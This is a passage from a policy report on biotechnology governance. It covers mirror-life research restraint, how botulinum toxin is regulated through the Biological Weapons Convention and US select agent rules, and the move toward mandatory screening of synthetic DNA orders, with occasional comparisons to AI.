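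Their case begins with the immune system, which detects microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes, so people, animals and plants might all fail to notice an infection. In soil and water, the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might also fail to recognize it. A mirror bacterium would find less food than its natural relatives, but even a slow-growing microbe can spread widely if almost nothing kills it. According to *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 review of mirror bacteria, it could be dangerous without producing toxins because it could keep growing inside its host. Most antibiotics are also chiral, so they would probably have little effect. Chemists could make mirror antibiotics, but these would work less well in patients whose immune systems were not fighting the infection, and no one could treat every wild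 plant and animal.

Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. The two signatories writing in Think Global Health doubt that this safeguard would be secure, because others could later remove it.

The organisers of the 2026 conference in Singapore wrote in The Straits Times that creating mirror life would bring hardly any real benefit beyond the scientific achievement. If they are right, even a small chance of irreversible harm would outweigh the benefit, so the case for restraint does not require a high probability of disaster.

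Some scientists think the chance is very small. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects a mirror organism to do badly because natural organisms compete fiercely and most of the food has the wrong handedness. Ellington told Ornes that, among threats to humanity, this one was "about position 382 on my list". Other critics point out that carbohydrates called glycans already occur in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system can recognise both.

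Experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules could test part of the case, but they could not settle how a whole organism would behave. According to the notes of a January 2025 meeting between British government advisers and experts, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life comes into being. Since nobody could reverse a test that went badly, this uncertainty is a reason to wait. The critics mostly object to limits on earlier research, and few argue for building the organism.

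### The molecules worth keeping

The body's enzymes quickly break down many ordinary protein drugs but cannot easily break down the mirror versions, which therefore last longer and may provoke fewer immune reactions. The same property makes mirror bacteria alarming, but mirror molecules cannot reproduce.

Some of these drugs are already in use. Etelcalcetide, which consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. The Straits Times counts more than 20 approved medicines that contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes mirror-image drugs called Spiegelmers that neutralise a cancer growth factor by binding to it. Scientists have also developed mirror DNA for diagnostic tests, and they are studying mirror DNA as a long-lasting store of data and mirror enzymes that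 digest plastic.

Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, writes that dozens of research groups, including some at pharmaceutical companies, have studied mirror proteins, DNA and RNA over the past three decades (Zhu, 2025). His laboratory is one of the most prominent. People in industry also supported the warning. One signatory, Sebastian Oehm, founded and runs the synthetic biology company SynX Therapeutics.

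None of these products needs a living mirror cell, but they are expensive to make. Left-handed glucose was patented decades ago as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to produce and never reached the market. A cheaper way to make mirror molecules would be valuable, and the most disputed research in the field might provide one.

### How far back to draw the line

A rule against creating the organism is easy to state, and it has wide support. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee wants a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's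 Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" but made a milder recommendation, a global forum to develop rules. In July, the U.S. Government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms in a footnote to its policy on dangerous gain-of-function research.

All these proposals would still allow mirror molecules. The two signatories who wrote in Think Global Health want funders to refuse any project that aims to create a mirror bacterium but keep supporting research on mirror drugs. They admit that this does not settle what to do about projects that have another goal but would make a mirror bacterium easier to build.

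The main example is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version could assemble mirror proteins. Adamala would draw the line at building one, because she thinks the rest of the path to an organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that the estimate of 10 to 30 years would change if someone built one. Zhu has worked towards a mirror ribosome for a decade and wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away. He argues that a mirror ribosome could make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemical methods, and that a fundamental gap separates it from a living thing.

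The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a workshop in Washington in September 2025 at which scientists discussed the question without settling it. Ellington had doubts about the danger but suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Joel Schneider thought that significant technical hurdles might still separate a mirror ribosome from a self-replicating organism. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. James Smith wanted clear milestones at which research would stop while people weighed the evidence. He leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that requested the workshop. Some of the signatories helped to found it, and its funders include Coefficient Giving.

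As chemical synthesis improves, companies will lose less by giving up the ribosome, because they will be able to get the same molecules another way. Chemists have become more efficient at making large mirror proteins since the 2024 warning, according to The Straits Times, but the Centre for Future Generations still describes large-scale production as a bottleneck. A method that is adequate for research or for a small, costly drug may be too expensive for a bulk product. At present, giving up the ribosome would mean giving up a possible saving of unknown size.

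Badly written rules can also stop more than intended. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop that some early bans on human cloning defined it so poorly that they covered ordinary laboratory work. In her view, a moratorium with no criteria for ending it amounts to a prohibition. She also recalled that a 2016 US assessment of worldwide threats listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction, and that later assessments downgraded it and then dropped it.

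That example is a fair warning about early alarm, but it supports the critics only in part. Officials could watch gene editing in use and revise their opinion. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that mirror life does not allow this kind of learning, because the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They want the United States to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint.

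For the steps in between, John Evans and four colleagues propose a middle course between permission and prohibition in *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), with researchers stopping at set decision points to evaluate the work. The organisers of the Singapore conference similarly propose that scrutiny increase as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. Either scheme could be combined with a complete ban on the organism, which seems to fit the evidence better than a single cutoff between permitted and prohibited work. The American footnote covers only the ban on creating mirror organisms and does not mention ribosomes.

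### What money would change

Restraint came early because scientists had little to lose. Those who stopped gave up grants and an exciting project, but they had no customers, factories or shareholders. Few laboratories were involved, so a handful of researchers could personally contact most of the important people. Some of those who knew most about building a mirror cell gave up the goal themselves, which made it hard to dismiss the warning as outsiders' fear. Researchers also had time to act, since the danger was probably at least a decade away.

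Even so, some scientists may not have stopped. The signatories in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life, but Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Those laboratories may have since dropped that goal.

If a company could earn money from mirror bacteria, perhaps by using them to make drugs more cheaply, several of these advantages would disappear. Glass, who calls perfect containment "a myth", can imagine such a company calling its organism completely safe and promising to contain it.

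The influence of funders would probably weaken first. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says funders and academic publishers hold the real power over scientific careers. A profitable company needs neither grants nor journal articles, and it can keep its methods secret. The American prohibition would not stop it as long as it paid for the work itself. Profits would also attract competitors, each of which could argue that the others would go ahead anyway, as Amodei argues about AI companies. Personal refusals would matter less too, because a company can replace an employee who objects, whereas Adamala could end her own research.

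Esvelt thinks the argument should hold even then, because no small fraction of the economy is worth the risk of losing everything. This is ethically persuasive if the danger is real. But a company with sales to protect would have a strong reason to fund and publicise the case that the danger is exaggerated, and the evidence is uncertain enough to allow this. That is the practical reason to ban something before anyone earns money from it, as some people also propose for superintelligent AI.

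A good substitute would be more dependable than goodwill, because if chemists can make a drug without a living mirror cell, a company has little reason to build one, however much the drug earns. But the UN advisers pointed out that progress in making mirror molecules could also reduce the cost of creating a mirror microbe. Improving the substitute would therefore weaken the commercial motive while making the organism easier to build for anyone who wanted it for another reason, such as an extremist group.

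The dispute over mirror ribosomes suggests that restraint weakens when there may be a product. Zhu and Adamala have read the same warning, and neither is trying to build a mirror organism. They disagree about the ribosome, which Zhu has spent ten years trying to make and which might be useful to drug companies. Interests explain only part of their disagreement, because a ribosome cannot spread by itself, which makes the case against it weaker. Still, nearly all the researchers who have given up a line of research were working towards an organism that had no buyers.

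## Botulinum toxin: a weapon agent sold as a medicine

The bans on enhancing pathogens and on creating mirror organisms took no known product off the market, but a ban on botulinum toxin would remove Botox and its competitors, which use the toxin as their active ingredient. The toxin comes from a soil bacterium, *Clostridium botulinum*. It is one of the most poisonous substances known, and several countries have developed it as a weapon. Governments have outlawed the weapon and kept the medicine legal through rules on who may hold the toxin, how much and for what purpose. These rules let a large market continue within a country, but they are much harder to enforce between countries because the only way to find out what a foreign factory is really for is to go inside it.

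### The same molecule as poison and medicine

Botulinum toxin stops nerves from releasing the chemical signal that makes muscles contract. A person who swallows or inhales enough of it develops botulism, a paralysis that can kill by stopping the muscles used for breathing. Injecting a minute amount into a single muscle weakens it for about three months. Doctors use these injections to treat chronic migraine, spasms of the neck and eyelids, limb stiffness after a stroke, overactive bladder and heavy sweating. Cosmetic injections relax the muscles that crease the skin between the eyebrows and around the eyes. The toxin's medical and poisonous effects both come from blocking nerve signals, so chemists could not remove the dangerous property and still have a drug.

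The medicine grew out of weapons research. During the Second World War, American scientists studied the toxin at Camp Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. One of them, Edward Schantz, later supplied it to Alan Scott, a San Francisco eye surgeon who wanted to treat crossed eyes without an operation. US regulators approved Scott's drug in 1989, and the company that bought it renamed it Botox. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing the toxin as a weapon. In 1995 it admitted to UN inspectors that it had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated toxin before the 1991 Gulf War and had loaded part of it into bombs and missile warheads.

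AbbVie (2026), the American company that now owns Botox, reported 2025 sales of $3.769 billion for its medical uses and $2.602 billion for its cosmetic ones. The total, about $6.4 billion, was roughly a tenth of the company's revenue. Medical sales grew by nearly 15 percent from the previous year, while cosmetic sales fell by about 4 percent. A ban would end these sales and those of competitors such as Dysport and Xeomin, and many patients would lose a treatment.

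This revenue comes from very little toxin. A standard vial contains about five billionths of a gram, roughly one ten-thousandth the weight of a grain of table salt. At a few hundred dollars a vial, AbbVie's annual sales would amount to well under a gram of toxin. A company could not justify holding kilograms of it by citing medical demand, so the quantity someone holds is good evidence of what they want it for.

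### A treaty about purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts microbes and toxins by purpose rather than by listing forbidden ones. In Article I, each state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in Giordano, 2025, *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*). Prophylactic means preventing disease, for example by vaccination. A second clause forbids, in any quantity, weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

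Article I is a purpose test, which forbids something based on what it is for and how much of it someone holds, rather than what it is. A hospital's stock of botulinum toxin passes, and so does the larger stock of a factory that supplies hospitals. Toxin the factory made for an army to use as a weapon would fail, even though it would be chemically identical. A list of forbidden substances could not make this distinction, because it would have to either outlaw the drug or permit the weapon. A list written in 1972 would also have omitted everything biologists have learned to make since. Giordano, who directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University, thinks the broad wording was instrumental in the treaty's survival through decades of scientific progress.

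The drawback of judging by purpose is that nobody can observe it. The treaty lets a state keep dangerous agents for "protective" purposes, such as testing vaccines, masks and detectors. This is sensible, but it also gives a government that wants a weapon an excuse. Giordano adds that disputes under the treaty now depend on interpretation. A laboratory with automated fermenters and fast gene-editing equipment might be doing peaceful research or building the capacity to make a weapon, and Article I gives little guidance on such early steps. For botulinum toxin, quantity resolves much of this doubt because the lawful trade needs so little. Quantity is less helpful for living agents, because a small culture can quickly grow into a large one.

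### Licences, limits and exemptions

The treaty binds governments, which must each control their own laboratories and companies through domestic law. The United States does this for the most dangerous organisms and toxins with its select agent rules. Unlike the Convention, these rules begin with a list. *HHS select agents and toxins*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has 36 entries, from Ebola virus to ricin. Botulinum toxin and the bacteria that make it are in Tier 1, which carries additional requirements. Listing does not make a substance illegal, but people generally need permission to have it.

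The government grants permission by issuing a certificate. The eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires an organisation to appoint a responsible official, whom the government must approve after a security check. Private organisations and their owners need the same approval. Officials may also inspect the site before issuing the certificate. The certificate covers one location, named agents and specified activities, and lasts at most three years.

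Small amounts of toxin are exempt from most of these requirements. A researcher, doctor, manufacturer or distributor who never controls more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin can hold it without registering. For ricin, a much weaker poison, the limit is 1,000 milligrams. Anyone who passes on a small amount must still record who is receiving it and what legitimate need they claim, and must report suspicious activity. One milligram is far more than a clinic would use, so below the limit the government relies heavily on suppliers to question buyers carefully.

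The regulations exempt small amounts of the toxin but not of the bacteria that produce it. A store of toxin shrinks as people use it, but a few bacteria can multiply and produce more. For the same reason, the regulations don't exempt small amounts of viruses. A quantity limit would be equally useless for an AI model's weights, because anyone who has them can copy them.

Medicines licensed under the drug laws have their own exemption from the select agent rules, "insofar as their use meets the requirements of such laws", in the text that FindLaw reproduces. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the manufacture of Botox for its fitness as a medicine, and the select agent programme regulates it for security. The programme's role ends once the toxin is in its final vials and ready for medical use, so a clinic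 can keep Botox without registering. The health secretary can reimpose the rules on an approved product if public safety requires it.

Controls are therefore strictest in the factory, where a single theft could yield a dangerous amount, and loosest in the clinic, where a thief would have to collect an enormous number of vials. AbbVie's sales suggest that manufacturers can afford these controls. But the arrangement has some unusual advantages: the toxin is a physical substance, lawful users need very little of it, and its manufacturers must open their plants to American regulators or lose the right to sell in the United States.

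### What foreign inspectors would have needed

The Convention gives no foreign inspector a comparable right. The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret germ-warfare programmes while they were members, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* recounts. From 1987, member states exchanged information about their activities under a political commitment with no legal force. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol, an addition to the treaty that would let outsiders check whether members were complying with the treaty.

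*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) describes the draft's three main elements. States would declare each year which of their plants could be used for either peaceful or military purposes. Inspectors could investigate a site after a state presented evidence of a violation and an international council voted to proceed. They could also make routine visits to declared plants without any accusation of a violation.

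The paper is a joint statement by a committee of the Federation of American Scientists and a group representing PhRMA, the trade association of American drug makers. Both accepted declarations and investigations of suspected violations. The scientists also thought routine visits were essential, but the companies thought the visits' value did not justify the risk to trade secrets and reputations.

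Companies had some reason to worry about inspections. A drug maker may have put much of its investment into a single strain of bacterium, and a congressional bill of 1999 warned that losing such a strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Routine visits could also lead the public to suspect an innocent company of making weapons. In a 1998 position paper, which BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes and disputes, PhRMA argued that the expense would eventually affect the price and availability of medicines. In 1994 Russian officials had visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement with the United States and Britain, and the State Department's poor handling of the visit left the industry warier of foreign inspectors.

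The negotiators tried to meet these concerns with managed access, a procedure that American chemical companies had helped to design for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors and their hosts would negotiate what the inspectors could see. The hosts could withhold confidential material but had to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions some other way. According to Klotz and colleagues, both groups wanted American law to give these decisions to each site's manager, arguing that the manager knows best which information is secret. That is true, but the law would also let a manager with something to hide make these decisions.

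Drug companies already let inspectors into their factories, because regulators will not approve a medicine without checking how it is made. A commentary printed alongside the joint paper reports one specialist's view that it would be hard to make forbidden products in secret at a plant under regular inspection of this kind. This weakens the claim that companies cannot tolerate inspection. But companies accept drug inspections in return for permission to sell a medicine. They would get nothing in return for an arms inspection, and the inspector may come from a country with competing firms.

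### How the protocol collapsed

In the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, replaced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages with a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that when the talks resumed in July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported his text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States would not accept the text, even with changes. Other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few had expected it to reject the whole approach.

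Mahley gave trade secrets as one of his reasons. In the speech, which USINFO published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he explained that a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market and its potential profit, and that the ordinary layout of its equipment can show why it is efficient. Inspectors might infer such things even if the company used managed access extensively. Such extensive use might also make the company look guilty, and the company could refute an accusation only by revealing the information it had tried to protect.

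He also argued that the inspections would not work. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give accurate or complete information. They estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and the facilities often changed. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for. Their immediate ingredients are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can visit every such plant regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, which is why Vaynman and Volpe placed biotechnology among the hardest technologies to control by treaty. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, recalls that early efforts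 to restrict biological weapons even considered controls on breweries.

Mahley objected both that inspectors would learn too much and that they would learn too little. Both objections could be right, because an inspector might easily discover how a company makes its vaccine without finding out what it made in the same tank last month. If so, weaker inspections would still leave honest companies at risk, and stronger ones would not reliably expose a dishonest government.

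Several other disputes had little to do with companies. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme in the talks and did not want to expose its work to adversaries. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency both had secret projects that inspections might have revealed. Some delegations wanted states that joined the protocol to abandon separate export controls on biological equipment, which the United States refused to do. Others tried to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks, or to define terms in the original treaty in ways that Mahley thought would narrow its ban. He also doubted that the US Senate would ratify the protocol. The talks might have stalled even without the American decision, because some governments were withholding agreement until they got what they wanted.

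Industry played a limited part in the protocol's rejection. The protections it sought weakened the proposed inspections, which added to officials' doubts about whether the protocol was worth having. But the government also had military secrets to protect, and it was free to overrule the companies. James Leonard, a former US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told a House subcommittee two weeks before the rejection that the government should finish the protocol despite its flaws. He spoke at the hearing where Mahley gave the testimony published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

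Some people in the industry later questioned whether the conflict was unavoidable. CSIS, a Washington research centre, worked with more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug companies on plans for trial inspections (CSIS, 2004). The group built on the work of earlier industry experts who had disputed the prevailing view that effective monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets. These plans are weaker evidence than a successful trial would be, but they show that company opinion was less uniform than PhRMA's position suggested.

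The negotiating group then broke up without agreeing on a final declaration, and the treaty's review conference did the same at the end of the year, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*.

### Compliance in 2026

A quarter of a century later, the Convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group on issues including compliance and verification. In March 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, still described a verification mechanism as something for the future. States continue to rely on national laws and on reports about their own activities. These reports vary in quality, and some governments do not submit them.

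The main new proposal is to use AI. The United States has announced plans to use it to monitor compliance, and other officials and analysts have suggested that it could help detect secret weapons programmes. Smith and colleagues regard these ideas as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious, but see more immediate uses within countries. Laboratories now keep digital records of their stocks, equipment and visitors. Between inspections, software could check these records for discrepancies, much as drug manufacturers already use it to spot faults in production.

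Better software would ease the shortage of skilled inspectors that worried Mahley. It would not settle the argument about secrets, because a competitor could learn more from a plant's complete records than from a guided tour. Giordano suggests a more modest arrangement in which states invite one another's experts to visit and a permanent technical body studies disputed cases. A government with an illegal programme could decline to invite anyone, though repeated refusals might attract attention.

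The companies that sell botulinum toxin would probably be among the easiest to check, since regulators know where they make it and can estimate how much patients need. But a state that wanted the toxin as a weapon could instead make it in the fermenters of an ordinary vaccine factory, so inspectors would also have to examine companies that had never handled the toxin. Those companies earn nothing from biological weapons, but proving that they make none could cost them a great deal. The same difficulty would affect any agreement to monitor the training of AI models.

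## Made-to-order DNA: screening a general tool

Regulators can judge a stock of botulinum toxin by its size, because lawful users need so little. Gene synthesis is harder to regulate by quantity, because companies make whatever DNA sequence a customer orders. The same company might supply part of a cancer treatment, a gene for a new crop and, if nobody checked, a piece of a dangerous virus. Of all the parts of biotechnology, gene synthesis most closely resembles a general-purpose AI model. The main proposals would have sellers check each order and refuse the few that are dangerous, rather than ban gene synthesis altogether.

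### What the companies sell

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as letters, whose order carries instructions for a living cell. A customer submits a string of letters through a website, and the company builds the strand and mails it. Many companies also sell RNA, a close chemical relative, and the term "nucleic acids" covers both. A strand long enough to hold a gene typically costs $70 to $210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening projects, so they have a stake in the policy they recommend.

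Researchers use these strands to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests, medicines, crops and industrial processes. Manufacturers of mRNA vaccines work from a DNA template that contains synthetic genes, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*. The same chemistry joins the units whatever the sequence does, so an engineer could not build a synthesiser that can make only harmless DNA. Some dangerous sequences also have good uses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test more quickly whether treatments in use during an outbreak worked.

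The hazard became clear in 2002, when microbiologists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Their project cost $300,000, and IFP estimates that the genetic material would now cost less than $1,000. Making a virus still takes laboratory skill as well as DNA, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) put the American market at $1.6 billion in 2024 and cite a forecast of $9.3 billion by 2034. They give the United States 55 percent of the world market, though the estimate they cite appears to cover all of North America. These figures come from market-research firms and are approximate. The American market is about a quarter the size of AbbVie's worldwide Botox sales. Revenue understates what a ban would cost, because customers use cheap DNA to develop products worth far more.

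About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. According to IFP, a third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. Four large companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk trade, and dozens of smaller ones specialise in strands that are unusually long or hard to make.

### Checking an order

Screening software first compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the sequence, the customer's institution and the intended use before the company decides whether to fill the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the US health department's voluntary guidance, also recommends that everyone involved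 keep records when such sequences change hands. These records help investigators trace suspicious orders.

An order that produces a match may still be legitimate, since a laboratory developing a test for a dangerous virus may need part of the virus's sequence. Hovde and colleagues suggest giving screeners the government's list of laboratories registered to handle select agents, so that these laboratories need not prove their legitimacy again with every order.

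Companies have had to decide largely for themselves what counts as dangerous. About 1,400 known microbes cause human disease, and only a small fraction seriously threaten public health, farming or national security. But IFP wrote that, as of June 2026, no government had issued a standard detailed enough for companies to know which sequences to flag. A consortium of companies, scientists and policymakers has tried to fill the gap by sorting more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

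There seem to be no reliable public figures for the share of orders that companies flag or the smaller share they refuse. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. This suggests refusals are rare, but it is one seller's impression.

The evidence on cost is better. Comparing sequences is cheap, and several free programs do it. The main expense is staff time, because someone has to look up a customer's publications and employer and check sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. For a new customer who places a single $70 order, the manual check would cost a fifth of the order's price and the assisted one less than 2 percent. Regular customers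 would cost less per order if the company did not repeat the whole check each time.

Flagged orders cost more to screen. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for each one, which it calls conservative, and notes that some companies report about $20 for a customer check. If companies flagged one order in fifty, at €100 each, the average cost per order would rise by €2. The true share could be higher or lower, but it would have to be much higher for screening to make ordinary DNA expensive.

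Nearly all the companies and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest burden was not knowing what counts as "good enough" screening. Sellers worry that they are spending more on screening than their competitors, and buyers lose time because they cannot predict which orders a company will question or what documents it will want. A clear official standard might therefore make screening cheaper as well as stricter.

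### Why voluntary screening is fragile

Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, well before any government required its use, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Many of the leading sellers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to follow a common protocol. The consortium has 40 members from ten countries, according to Diggans (2025) in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a Twist Bioscience presentation. Hovde and colleagues write that it represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity and cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

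That estimate implies that companies screen about four in five orders. The share of companies that screen may differ, because a few large sellers handle many of the orders. IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and it says voluntary efforts have not come close enough to make the system secure.

A company that screens pays for specialists, delays some orders and loses an occasional sale. Nearly all the benefit goes to the public, which is a little safer from an attack that may never happen. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge less or deliver faster. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and expects some companies to eventually put revenue ahead of voluntary guidance. The problem gets worse as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of a check stays the same and becomes a larger share of the price.

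This explains why some companies have asked for regulation. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. A DNA seller that already screens would gain from a mandate because its competitors would have to pay for the same checks, whereas drug makers had nothing to gain from the arms inspections they opposed.

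A company can want a rule for that reason, and large companies sometimes support regulation because small ones can't afford it. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, consider this unlikely here. They argue that economies of scale in manufacturing keep newcomers out of the bulk market far more than screening does, and that small specialists often already know their customers from working closely with them. Free screening software supports their case. Still, support from companies that already screen is weaker evidence that the rules would cost every company little than that they would cost those companies little.

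Leaders of AI companies have backed mandatory screening too. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter calling for it in June 2026. They worry that AI will help people design pathogens, but ChinaTalk notes that the DNA sellers would bear most of the cost of screening.

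Supporters of mandatory screening disagree about how complete it must be. ChinaTalk argues that one badly regulated supplier can defeat the whole system. IFP replies that screening also deters people, because they cannot be sure which sellers will report them, and that records help the police afterwards. It compares screening to a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars carried the tracker, because thieves could not tell which ones did. In IFP's own model, screening by a small minority of companies achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than about half of them take part. The comparison with car theft is imperfect, because someone planning mass murder may be more patient and less afraid of arrest than a car thief. But on either view, voluntary screening by only some companies is inadequate.

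### The rules in late 2026

The United States has relied on its power as a funder, as it did with gain-of-function research. A 2024 framework told scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that declared they screened orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, some 15 months after the deadline set by President Trump's executive order of May 2025. Recipients of federal life-science money must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers rather than rely on their declarations. Scientists who break the rules can lose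 their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Specialists gave the policy a qualified welcome. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work so soon. Kevin Esvelt, who helped warn of the dangers of mirror life, expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

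The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories or companies. Suppliers with both public and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also withdraw the policy.

Closing this gap would take an act of Congress. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the main Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). It would also provide for audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).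 A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on 31 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and aims for a law early in the next Congress. California legislators have proposed similar state requirements, though Gammack would prefer one national rule.

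Britain has had only voluntary screening guidance since 2024. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The government was asked in Parliament in January 2026 for its view of the study, and a minister, Lord Vallance, replied in February that officials had invited the centre to present its findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). Ministers have since considered legislation, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option is to amend existing law to make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious requests.

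No law requires screening across the European Union either, but the proposed EU Biotech Act would impose it directly in every member state. RAND compared three approaches over ten years and estimated annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for conditions attached to EU research grants, and €4.6 billion for a universal mandate. American policy most resembles the second approach. RAND's estimates depend heavily on guesses about how often synthetic DNA would otherwise cause a disaster, and its funders included Sentinel Bio. Their ranking is more believable than the amounts, since a mandate covers sellers that the other approaches miss.

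National rules can influence companies abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. A similar incentive may influence some Chinese suppliers, but only while they want American customers. ChinaTalk therefore proposes adding screening to the US-China talks on AI, and says neither government has a strong reason to refuse.

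### Refusing orders one at a time

Companies make dangerous and harmless DNA by the same process, but they can check what each customer orders before making it and refuse dangerous requests. Some AI companies similarly offer one model under different restrictions to different customers. A company that refuses an order loses that sale but keeps the rest of its business. Screening works only if the seller can recognise a dangerous order and the buyer cannot easily get the DNA another way.

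DNA meets the first condition unusually well. Sentinel Bio and its research partners examined more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including the sale of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A supplier can tell from a sequence whether a customer wants part of the smallpox virus or DNA for a glowing protein, while an order for pipettes gives no sign of their purpose. AI may make screening harder because it can help scientists design sequences that are less like those found in nature. Developers are responding with software designed to predict what a sequence would do, instead of only comparing it with known threats.

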